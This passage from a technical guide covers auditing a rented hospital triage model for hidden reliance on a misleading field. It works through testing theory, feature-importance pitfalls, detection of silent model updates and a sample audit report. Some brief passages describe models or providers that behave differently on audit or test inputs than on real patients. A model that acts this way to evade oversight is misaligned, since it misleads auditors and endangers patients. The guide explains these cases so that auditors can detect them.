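and a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 6. An auditor can estimate both shares by having someone check a sample of images from each tagged group.

Tag errors are often mostly in one direction. Unlisted drains like those Pedersen and colleagues found could partly explain why the gap in their own test was so small. If every "drain" tag is right but a share *m* of the "no drain" group actually has drains, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *m*.

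These corrections assume that the tag errors are unrelated to the model's performance. But a tagging program may miss the same faint drains that the diagnostic model misses. The model would treat those images like drain-free ones, so the wrong tags wouldn't shrink the gap, and dividing by 1 − 2ρ would exaggerate it. Whoever checks the tags should therefore record how visible each missed drain is, and the auditor should compare the model's results on missed and tagged drains before applying any correction.

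## When test inputs differ from real ones

The tests for an unnamed feature use coin-toss records, which look nothing like the hospital's real patient records. But an auditor who sends only real records cannot tell apart two fields whose values match in every record.

### A model with a fallback rule

Suppose the supplier's software checks each record for contradictions. The form has 50 pairs of fields that cannot both be "yes", such as "newborn" and "retired". If a record has no such contradiction, the software copies the portable field. Otherwise it ignores that field and answers "urgent" when at least two of low oxygen, lung shadow and fever are present. Real patients never have contradictory records, so every answer the hospital receives depends only on the portable field.

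A coin-toss record has no contradiction in a given pair with probability 3/4, and none in any of the 50 pairs with probability (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about 1 in 1.8 million. The chance that any of 299 such records has no contradictions is about 1 in 6,000. The auditor therefore almost certainly sees only the fallback rule, which differs from every single-feature rule on at least a quarter of coin-toss records. The test rejects, and the hospital concludes that no single field decides the output, even though the model's distance from the portable rule is zero on the hospital's own patients.

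The supplier may not have intended to deceive anyone, since checking forms for errors is ordinary practice. The coin-toss test can also raise a false alarm. If a model weighed the symptoms properly for real patients but copied one field whenever a record was contradictory, the test would classify it as a single-feature model.

### Two fields that always agree

Suppose the form also has a field for "X-ray taken at the bedside" that has matched the portable field in every record so far. A model that copies the portable field and a model that copies the bedside field then give the same answer for every real patient. Under Yadav and colleagues' definition, an auditor cannot tell from those records which field the model uses.

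A single constructed record of a portable scan taken away from the bedside is enough to tell the two models apart. On records whose fields are set by coin toss, they disagree half the time. The difference will matter to the hospital only if staff ever take a portable scan away from the bedside or a fixed-machine scan at it. For example, they might use a portable scanner in the X-ray room while the fixed machine is under repair. One model would then call everyone scanned there urgent, and the other would call them all not urgent.

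### Querying only real records

*Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) studies testers that can query only inputs from a pool. This restriction is natural when the answers come from laboratory tests or human judgement. A laboratory can test whether a patient has diabetes, but not whether the same patient would have it at a different age or height. An auditor faces the same restriction if the supplier accepts only the records of registered patients.

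A pool tester must accept any model that matches a single-feature rule on the operating distribution, however the model behaves on other inputs. It must therefore accept the model with the fallback rule, and that acceptance gives the hospital the warning it needs.

The disadvantage is that the number of queries now grows with the number of features, *n*. Balcan and colleagues prove that testing for a single-feature function from a pool of coin-toss records takes at least on the order of log *n* queries, even if the tester only has to distinguish single-feature functions from completely random ones.

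Suppose there are a million yes/no features and the auditor picks ten records from the pool. Each feature has one of 1,024 possible patterns of values across those records. The features are spread almost evenly over these patterns, so about 977 of them perfectly match whatever ten answers the model returns. This would happen even if the supplier had chosen each answer by coin toss, so the ten answers are no evidence that one feature decides the output.

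Each further query halves the number of matching features. After 20 queries, a random model still matches at least one feature about 61% of the time. After 25 queries, this falls to 3%.

An auditor who can construct records avoids the problem by making some answer patterns impossible in a column. In the XOR check, the third record is *x* ⊕ *y*, so only four of the eight possible three-answer patterns can occur there. A random model produces one of the other four half the time and fails. A pool of random records almost never contains such a triple, and Balcan and colleagues prove that choosing carefully from the pool doesn't help enough. When *n* is large, for any choice of up to ½ log₂ *n* records, no answer pattern matches more than 1.2 times its expected share of the features.

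Learning which feature the model uses also takes on the order of log *n* queries, because each answer rules out about half of the wrong features. Testing therefore saves at most a constant factor over learning here. It can save more for other properties. Suppose a model uses only age and labels patients urgent in *d* separate age ranges. Learning the ranges takes a number of queries proportional to *d*, but testing from a pool takes a number that doesn't depend on *d*.

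For a single feature, the auditor needs only modestly more records in practice. The bound of 1,057 records for finding a rule consistent with all the answers applies to any mix of patients, provided the auditor draws the records at random from that mix. If a single-feature rule matches the triage model's answers on all 1,057 records drawn from the hospital's patients, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the model departs from that rule on fewer than 1% of those patients. With a million fields instead of 1,024, the auditor would need only 1,742 records.

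### How long conflict cases take to collect

Real records are less informative than coin-toss records because their fields are correlated. If another field agrees with the portable field for 95% of patients, a random query has a 5% chance of distinguishing a model that copies one from a model that copies the other. It takes 59 random queries to raise that chance to 95%. An auditor who reads the pool first can pick a patient for whom the two fields differ and needs only one query.

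Cases where the portable field conflicts with the right answer are harder to find, because the auditor has to know the right answer. If the two agree on 95% of records, the auditor will need 2,000 random records on average to find 100 conflict cases, and should plan for about 2,350 to be 95% sure of finding at least that many. At ten minutes per record, doctors would spend about 333 hours judging 2,000 patients. The auditor could then query the model on just the 100 conflict cases.

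If the supplier accepts constructed records, the auditor can reverse the portable field in records where it was right. The auditor needs only about 105 judged records to get 100 conflict cases this way. But these artificial cases mostly involve patients whose condition was plain to the staff, while many real conflict cases involve patients who looked better or worse than they were, so a model may do well on the artificial cases and badly on the real ones.

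### Combining real and constructed records

In distribution-free testing, the auditor can draw real records at random and construct any others. Distance is measured over the distribution of real inputs, which the auditor doesn't need to know in advance.

For a single feature, the earlier test needs only one change. The auditor still uses 11 constructed queries to identify a field, but then verifies the rule on 299 real records instead of 299 coin-toss records. The test still takes 310 queries and has the same error rates, which now apply to the hospital's patients. Balcan and colleagues cite a result by Halevy and Kushilevitz that, for a fixed ε, the number of queries need not grow with the number of features.

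This guarantee does not cover the model with the fallback rule. A distribution-free tester only has to accept models that follow one feature on every possible input, and this model does so only on realistic ones. The constructed queries would usually trigger the fallback and lead the tester to the wrong field, which would then fail verification on real records.

| What the auditor may send | Queries to test for a single feature among *n* | Verdict on the model with the fallback rule |
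|---|---|---|
| Any record, with distance measured on coin-toss records | some multiple of 1/ε | must reject |
| Only records from a pool of real ones | at least on the order of log *n*, even if fields are independent | must accept |
| Real and constructed records, with distance measured on real ones | a fixed number for a fixed ε | may do either |

*Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) starts from a short argument about rules that use at most *k* features. Suppose the model is ε-far from every such rule, meaning that it disagrees with each one on at least a share ε of real patients. If we draw a real record, keep its values in any fixed set of at most *k* fields and redraw all the others by coin toss, the model's answer changes with probability at least ε. To see why, suppose the coin tosses are fixed before the record is drawn. The model's answer to the altered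 record then depends only on the chosen fields, so it follows a rule with at most *k* features. The model's answer to the original record differs from that rule's answer with probability at least ε.

The auditor can use this to search for fields that change the answer. The auditor draws a real record and redraws all the fields by coin toss. If the answer changes, the halving procedure from the group test finds one field that can change it, in at most ten further queries with 1,024 fields. From then on, the auditor keeps that field fixed and repeats the procedure with new real records. To test whether the model depends on at most three fields, the auditor rejects it on finding a fourth. With ε = 1% and a 5% risk of missing a model that is ε-far, the search takes at most about 3,500 queries, whatever the mix of patients. An auditor who rejects a model can name four fields and, for each, show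 two records that prove the field can change the answer.

More elaborate versions search over groups of fields, so the number of queries no longer depends on how many fields the form has. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Chen and colleagues' tester uses about *k*²/ε queries. *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Bshouty, 2020) reduces this to about *k*/ε, but its tester sometimes rejects a model that does depend on only *k* features. This can happen when two relevant fields fall into the same random group, and the chance of that is at most one in six for *k* = 3.

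These methods choose later queries based on earlier answers, which matters a lot when *k* is large. Chen and colleagues prove that a tester that fixes its constructed queries in advance needs at least on the order of 2<sup>*k*/3</sup> queries. But on coin-toss records, fixing the queries in advance only raises the number from about *k* to about *k*<sup>3/2</sup>.

An auditor might assume a convenient distribution and check that the data satisfy it. Lange and Qiao (2025) examine this approach to learning a rule in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*. Constructed queries can normally make it much faster to learn a rule with *k* features from coin-toss inputs. But if the learner must also guarantee a near-best rule whenever the data pass the check, the queries cannot make learning dramatically faster than random samples alone would. In their proof, Lange and Qiao replace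 the answers to the constructed queries with coin tosses, which they can do because those answers need not reveal anything about the real data. The result concerns the computing time needed to learn complicated rules, so it does not prevent an auditor from testing for a single feature, where a computer can try all 2,048 rules almost instantly.

### Shuffling fields that go together

Permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the records, also creates impossible inputs when that column is related to others. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women, so it has to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its training data.

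In one experiment, the outcome depended only on one feature, *x*₁, apart from a little noise. A second feature, *x*₂, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with *x*₁. Researchers trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 points. Where there was plenty of data, the predictions depended almost entirely on *x*₁. But there was almost no data where one feature was high and the other low. For such points, some trees used training examples with high values of both features and others used examples with low values of both, so the prediction also varied with *x*₂. Shuffling *x*₂ moved many test points into this region, which made an irrelevant feature look important. Neural networks failed for a different reason. In regions without training data, 100 networks trained in the same way gave widely varying predictions.

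In a larger simulation with ten features, two correlated features each had the same effect on the outcome as each of three independent ones. For the forests and networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. For linear models, it ranked the features correctly. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak but not when it was strong.

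Hooker and Mentch judge a feature's importance by its role in producing the outcome, whereas an auditor wants to know its role in the model. A forest that responds to *x*₂ in the empty region does use *x*₂ there. The dependence that shuffling detects is therefore real, but it may appear only on inputs that ordinary patients never produce, so an auditor can wrongly conclude that it affects their predictions.

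The distortion can be large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression with interactions between pairs of features to a standard dataset of 506 Boston house prices. Shuffling a zoning variable raised the model's squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is about 84. Restricting the shuffle to plausible values reduced the increase to 0.72. SHAP, a popular method of explaining single predictions, also evaluates the model on artificial inputs. For a house worth 8.8 on the dataset's price scale, the model predicted about −1,000 on one of those inputs. The random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, so the size of the distortion depends on the model as well as the correlations.

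### Drawing replacement values from similar records

Conditional resampling replaces a value with one that is plausible given the rest of the record. For the portable field, the auditor estimates the probability of a portable scan from the patient's other fields, then sets the field to "yes" with that probability. If 90% of bedridden patients have portable scans, the auditor sets the field to "yes" for a bedridden patient 90% of the time.

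For numerical features, Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each value to its position on a bell curve. They predict each feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. They prove that the new data have the same distribution as the old if a Gaussian copula describes the features, meaning that the converted features vary together like correlated bell curves. Real data may not satisfy this condition. In the Boston data, another method that relies on the same condition left the zoning variable's importance at 54 instead of 0.72.

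Conditional resampling, like Fisher and colleagues' variant of model reliance, measures only what a feature adds to the others. In a version of the ten-feature simulation, raising the correlation between two features from 0 to 0.9 lowered the correct value of this measure for each feature from 0.167 to 0.033, although their effects on the outcome had not changed. In the hospital, the bedside field always matches the portable field, so the resampled portable value would always equal the original. The portable field would then have an importance of zero, even in a model that copies it.

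In this case the auditor should change both fields together and report the result for "portable scan at the bedside". Changing both also helps with paired edits. Suppose one of the 50 contradictory pairs is "portable scan" and "walked to the X-ray room". Reversing only the portable field for a patient who walked would trigger the fallback rule, and the model's answer might not change. Reversing the walking field too keeps the record plausible, so the model's usual rule applies.

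### What past logs can settle

With past logs, the auditor can run a conditional randomisation test, which needs no new queries. It asks whether the logged answers match the real portable column better than they match artificial columns with the same relationship to the other fields:

1. Count how often the logged answers agree with the real portable column.
2. Create 999 artificial portable columns by conditional resampling, without using the model's answers.
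3. Count the agreement between the logged answers and each artificial column.
4. Divide the number of columns that agree at least as well as the real one, including the real one itself, by 1,000. The result is the *p*-value.

If the model's answers are unrelated to the portable field once the other fields are accounted for, the real column is one more draw from the same distribution as the resampled columns. A *p*-value of 0.05 or less will then occur at most 5% of the time. This holds for any model, but only if the probabilities used for resampling are correct.

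Suppose the other fields for the 1,000 invented patients show who is urgent. The flawless model's answers agree with the real portable column for 950 patients. They also agree with artificial columns that preserve the link between urgency and portable scans for about 950, so the test correctly finds nothing unusual. The copying model's answers agree with the real column for all 1,000 patients and with the artificial ones for about 905, which gives the smallest possible *p*-value, 0.001.

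If the auditor wrongly assumes that every patient has a 50% chance of a portable scan, the artificial columns agree with the flawless model's answers for only about 500 patients. The test then returns 0.001 for a model that never uses the field. Smaller errors in the probabilities can cause the same false alarm, and even slight errors matter when the log is large.

An auditor cannot tell from logs alone whether a model relies on the portable field. With 1,023 other fields, probably no two patients in the log match on all of them. A supplier could then build a lookup table that ignores the portable field, identifies each patient from the other fields and returns exactly the logged answers. So even if the real model copies the portable field, the log is also consistent with a model that ignores it. To rule out the lookup table, the auditor has to assume something about how portable scans relate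 to the other fields, or that the model treats similar patients alike. If the supplier allows constructed queries, the auditor can test the dependence directly by reversing the field in a logged record and comparing the answers.

### Job applications in a realistic setting

Auditors often test language models with short, tidy prompts, which may be very different from the prompts used in practice. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, measured how much this difference can matter in hiring. They asked models whether to interview a candidate and changed the names on otherwise identical résumés to suggest a different race or gender. They used 111 information technology résumés from an earlier study. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, and the results are averaged over all four.

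With simple prompts, the models showed minimal bias. Karvonen and Marks then added details such as a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its public careers page. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12% between groups. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An auditor who had used only the simple prompts would have reported almost no reliance on race or gender.

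The bias also appeared when a correlated feature replaced the name. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students. A college also suggests prestige and region, so this edit alone could not show that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks therefore altered the parts of the open models' internal signals that encoded race, which someone with only query access could not have done. They had located those parts using a separate set of artificial prompts. Altering them substantially reduced the bias, which makes race a more likely explanation.

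A commenter on Karvonen and Marks's post about the study, *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, objected that real job advertisements mainly describe the work and its requirements, which the "realistic" prompts hardly mentioned. Karvonen agreed, explaining that the résumés covered such a wide range of experience that most candidates would not have suited any one job. The prompts were therefore more detailed than the simple ones but did not represent what employers send. Karvonen and Marks also cite a large study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found race and gender biases of only 1% to 2%.

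It is also unclear why the added details had this effect. According to the post, the top-10% instruction often raised the bias from about 2% to 10%, and Karvonen had no strong explanation. Perhaps a stricter standard puts more candidates near the cut-off, where a small influence can change the decision. Another commenter suggested that the models predict that hiring software at well-known companies will be biased. Testing companies with different reputations could help check this, but no one in the discussion reported doing so.

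Other researchers have found a bias in the same direction with a similar method. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes experiments in which Tambe and colleagues edited résumés and interview transcripts. The models rated women and people of colour more favourably than White men. A common measure that compares outcomes between groups had shown some disparities, but too imprecisely to support strong conclusions.

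The hospital's safest source of test inputs is therefore the live system, with its full referral letters, instructions to the model and actual cut-off for "urgent". If the auditor shortens the letters or leaves out the instructions to simplify the test, a low count of changed answers may not apply to the live system.

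## Running and reporting an audit of a deployed system

A hospital that rents a triage model sends its records to a pipeline that includes the model and other software. Before the model runs, this software may fill in missing fields or crop the X-ray. Afterwards, it may apply a cut-off to the model's output or override it for certain patients. The auditor tests the whole pipeline at once. This is useful to the hospital because patients get the pipeline's decision, but it doesn't show which part caused a fault. If the software that fills in missing fields estimated an oxygen reading differently for portable scans, the pipeline's output would change just as it would if the model itself used the portable field.

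Many services return a decision but no score, so the auditor sees an effect only in patients whose scores the edit moves across the cut-off. Suppose a portable scan adds 5 points to every patient's score out of 100, and the cut-off is 60. The decision depends on the scanner only for patients who would score between 55 and 60 without a portable scan. If they make up 3% of arrivals, the influence is 3%. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 40, and 10% of arrivals would score between 35 and 40 without a portable scan, the influence rises to 10% even though the model is the same.

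The auditor also pays for each query, and hourly query limits can spread an audit over days or weeks. The supplier may update the service during that time.

### Noticing a change of version

An auditor can send each patient's original and edited records within moments of each other, in random order, so that a model update comes between the two records in very few pairs. If the auditor instead sends all the originals on Monday and all the edited copies on Friday, and an update on Wednesday changes 3% of the answers, the portable field will appear to have an influence of 3% even if the model never uses it. Some suppliers run two versions side by side and assign each request to one at random. If the versions disagree on 4% of records, two copies of the same record get different answers 2% of the time. The repeat-query control measures this variation along with other noise.

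Sending the pairs together protects the count, but it doesn't show which version of the model the count describes. The simplest way to check whether the model changed during the audit is to send a fixed set of records at the start and again at the end. Chen, Cai and colleagues (*Did the Model Change?*, 2021) did this over a year with commercial services that classify speech, facial expressions and the tone of texts. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7% on one dataset, partly because it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five". The team also cut the number of queries needed by up to 90% by grouping the records by true label and difficulty, then sending the most queries from the groups whose answers varied most.

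Accuracy is a poor way to detect that a model has changed, because an update can fix some errors and introduce others. *HAPI* (2022) reports that a Microsoft service changed 3% of its answers on a set of faces while its accuracy stayed nearly the same. The auditor should therefore compare the model's individual answers before and after an update.

Comparing answers is harder when they are free text, which may differ each time even if the model is unchanged. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two batches of answers to the same prompts. They count the positions at which two answers have the same character or word fragment, and calculate

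discrepancy = average match within batch 1 + average match within batch 2 − 2 × average match between the batches.

If both batches come from the same model, answers match as well between batches as within them, and the expected discrepancy is zero. To judge an observed discrepancy, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the batches many times and count how often the shuffled batches give a value at least as large. For a yes/no answer, the discrepancy is twice the average squared change in the probability of "yes", which is also the measure used to handle uneven noise in paired edits.

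With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting simulated alterations such as compressing or watermarking the model. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested. All of Together AI's services passed. The hospital's auditor has no published version to use and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the test to resold access to language models, warns that a pass doesn't certify the model, because the test covers only the samples compared.

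A provider may update a model during an audit. To detect such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities returned for the most likely next words. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a two-week audit of one endpoint would have about a 3% chance of encountering a change. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change, though one said it made changes regularly. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach return the probabilities this method needs.

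Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model using only its answers. For most prompts, one first word is much more likely than any other, and a small change to the model doesn't alter that. For a few prompts, two words are almost equally likely, and a tiny change can make one of them clearly more likely. The team finds these prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those whose answers vary, then monitors them for a change in how often each answer appears. In tests on slightly altered models, this method had an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, compared with 0.61 for Gao and colleagues' test at the same cost.

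In 23 days of monitoring, 8 of 53 endpoints changed, a much higher rate than in the earlier study. The two studies covered different endpoints, so neither rate can be assumed to hold for a medical supplier. For one of the eight, the provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced the model with an entirely different one.

Near-ties rarely carry over from one model to another, so the auditor must search for new ones for each model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using one fixed set of prompts for every service. For the triage model, patients can serve as near-ties if the model's answer for them changes when the same query is repeated.

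### Which updates leave the verdict standing

A detected change means that the old verdict may no longer apply. Yan and Zhang use the example of a company that switches models after an audit to motivate a stricter audit, which they call manipulation-proof. Its estimate of the audited property must be accurate for every model in a known class that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. Yan and Zhang prove that this can take more queries than estimating the property for the current model alone.

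Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that a supplier who must preserve all those answers can barely change the model. They let the answers change and require only that the audited property stay the same. The supplier tells the auditor which class of models the update will come from. The auditor receives random inputs labelled with the current model's answers and looks for models in that class whose value of the property is within ε of the current model's, so an update to any of them leaves the verdict valid. The theorems give the number of labelled inputs the auditor needs to find one such model, or all of them.

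The theorems concern statistical parity (also called demographic parity), a form of group fairness. If the class of models is finite, the sample size needed to find one suitable model grows with the logarithm of the number of models and with 1/ε². The logarithm arises because the results must be reliable for every candidate, and the risk of at least one misleading result is at most the sum of the individual risks.

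For an infinite class of models, Ajarra and Basu define the SP dimension, which measures how many different patterns of treating the two groups the models can produce. They prove that a suitable model can be found exactly when this dimension is finite. The SP dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample is large enough. A supplier who reserves the right to install any model therefore can't get a lasting verdict from this method.

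Their experiments, on criminal-justice and school data, give weaker support. They report parity errors below a tolerance of 0.005 in the text, but errors of 0.023 and 0.008 in the summary for 1,000 samples.

An update can change a feature's influence without changing the parity gap. Among the 1,000 invented patients, the flawless model ignores the portable field but has a parity gap of 90 points between portable patients and the others. Suppose the supplier replaces it with a model that copies the portable field for 95% of patients and reverses it for the remaining 5%, selected using unrelated fields. The parity gap is still 90 points, but the portable field's influence has risen from 0 to 100%.

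The idea of disclosing updates in advance also applies here. If the supplier lists 20 planned versions before the auditor draws any records, and lets the auditor query each one, 597 pairs are enough to keep the chance of missing an influence of 1% or more in any version below 5%. Testing a single version to the same standard takes 299 pairs. The guarantee fails if the supplier designs a version after seeing the pairs.

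An update can change the influence by at most the percentage of original records whose answers it alters plus the percentage of edited records whose answers it alters. This is because a pair can switch between "changed" and "unchanged" only if the update alters at least one of its two answers. If the influence was 8% and the update alters 2% of the answers in each group, the new influence lies between 4% and 12%.

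### Dependence on very rare inputs

The auditor needs about 3/ε random pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting a dependence that affects a share ε of patients. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per query, the cost becomes prohibitive as ε shrinks.

| The field matters for one patient in | Pairs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,995 | $300 |
| 1 million | 3 million | $300,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 billion | $300 million |

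Even well-chosen queries can miss a model's reliance on the portable field. Suppose the model uses that field only when 20 other binary fields show one particular combination, and the auditor knows which 20 fields but not which of the 1,048,576 combinations. Until the auditor tries the right one, the model's answers match those of a model that never uses the portable field, so each failure rules out only the combination tried. If all combinations are equally likely, a 95% chance of success takes 996,148 attempts. With 40 fields it takes about a trillion, or about 331 years at 100 attempts per second.

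An auditor who suspects a particular rare group can sample that group separately, and one who can inspect the code may find the rule directly. Otherwise, the auditor can only report the rarest dependence that the sample would probably have revealed. In a hospital with 50,000 patients a year, a one-in-a-million combination of features turns up by accident about once in 20 years, but that rarity offers little protection if someone can produce the combination on purpose.

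A provider may also answer queries that it recognises as a test differently from ordinary ones.

### A complete audit of the triage model

Suppose the hospital's searches have produced 12 candidate fields, including the portable field. On 20 February, before anyone sends a query, the hospital and the auditor write down the claim that reversing one of these fields changes the live service's decision for more than 1% of patients like last year's arrivals. If the edit would contradict a related field, such as "walked to the X-ray room", the auditor changes that field too.

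The auditor draws 2,000 of last year's records at random. Each record needs 16 queries: the original, an identical repeat, 12 edits, and the same two control edits as before, second desk and low oxygen. The auditor also sends another 300 records on both the first and last days to check for a change of version. At 5 cents each, the 32,600 queries cost $1,630. Doctors also make blind judgements of the right answer for all 2,000 patients, which costs far more than the queries.

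Testing 12 fields calls for a correction for multiple comparisons. If no field exceeded the threshold and each test independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 12 fields, so each gets a 99.58% interval instead of a 95% one. This makes the intervals nearly 50% wider, and the probability that all 12 contain their true values is at least 95%. If the auditor tested all 1,024 fields, the corrected intervals would be about twice as wide as uncorrected ones, but the edits alone would require more than two million queries.

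The audit runs from 2 to 6 March, with all 16 queries for a patient close together and in random order.

| Field reversed | Decisions changed, out of 2,000 | Influence after removing noise | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeat) | 20 | – | – |
| Second desk (control) | 21 | 0.1% | – |
| Low oxygen (control) | 398 | 19.3% | – |
| Portable scan | 176 | 8.0% | 6.1% to 9.8% |
| Registered at night | 56 | 1.8% | 0.7% to 2.9% |
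| Each of the other ten | at most 20 | no more than 0% | ends at 0.7% or lower |

The repeats disagree for 1% of patients, so the portable field's influence is (8.8% − 1%)/(1 − 2%) = 8.0%. The interval accounts for the nine patients whose decision changed both in the repeat and under the portable edit. The second-desk edit changes only slightly more decisions than the repeat does, so there is no sign that the service reacts to edits in general. Of the 300 version-check records, four get a different decision on the last day. Noise alone would produce about three such changes, and an update that altered 5% of decisions would produce about 18. The check could have missed a much smaller update.

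The correction changes the result for night registration. The uncorrected 95% interval, 1.1% to 2.6%, lies entirely above the threshold, but the corrected interval does not. The auditor therefore reports the field as undecided and proposes a new test of that field alone. With 6,000 new records, the interval would extend about 0.4 percentage points either side of the estimate.

The doctors' judgements show that the portable field pointed to the wrong answer for 100 of the 2,000 patients. The service is right on 71% of these conflict cases (95% interval 61% to 80%) and on 96% of the other 1,900 patients. To check whether the conflict cases are harder for other reasons, the auditor can use the decisions already collected for the same 100 patients with the portable field reversed, so that it points to the right answer. The service is right on 91 of those. The field therefore accounts for about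 20 of the 25 percentage points separating the two groups' accuracy.

The auditor writes the verdict in words:

> Between 2 and 6 March, at the usual cut-off, reversing the portable field changed the service's decision for about 8.0% of patients like last year's arrivals (6.1% to 9.8%, corrected for 12 fields). This exceeds the 1% threshold set on 20 February and corresponds to about 4,000 patients a year. The field does not determine the decision alone, since the service was still right for 71 of 100 patients when the field was misleading. The audit was inconclusive about the influence of night registration, and each of the ten other fields has an influence below 1%. These findings do not cover later versions of the service or dependence confined to very small groups.

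### Official guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that serves as a medical device. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) warns of models that rely on "data correlations that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". The document's definition of bias includes systematic errors tied to different input devices or healthcare settings, which would cover the portable scanner. It recommends evaluating performance across subgroups and asks manufacturers to list compatible input devices and any settings users can change, such as alert thresholds.

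These are recommendations in a document that the FDA still listed as a draft in July 2026. A manufacturer could follow the advice on subgroups and still not know how much one feature influences the decision.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's final guidance on updates, explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan describing intended changes. Once the FDA has authorised those changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new submission, so an approved device can change after an audit. The hospital should ask for the plan, which may give the auditor a starting list of updates to test.

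### What to look for in an audit report

A reader can check any report of this kind against the following items.

| The report should give | The error this guards against |
|---|---|
| The exact claim: influence, agreement with the field or accuracy lost | Taking "some decisions change" to mean "the field decides" |
| The threshold, and when the auditor set it | Picking a threshold to suit the result |
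| The version, settings, cut-off and dates | Applying the verdict to a service nobody tested |
| The source of the records, and any exclusions | Applying the result to patients unlike those in the sample |
| Everything that each edit changed | Blaming the scanner for a side effect of the edit |
| The results of repeats and control edits | Counting noise as influence |
| Every feature tested, including those with no effect | Presenting a lucky result among many as a discovery |
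| Counts and intervals as well as the verdict | Reading "no change seen" as "no influence" |
| Who judged the right answers, and what they could see | Trusting labels that follow the same shortcut |
| The number of conflict cases, and the accuracy on them | Letting a good overall score hide failures where the feature misleads |
| The rarest dependence the sample would probably have revealed | Clearing the model for small groups that the sample missed |
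| Whether the supplier knew about the audit | Assuming that the service treats patients as it treated the test |
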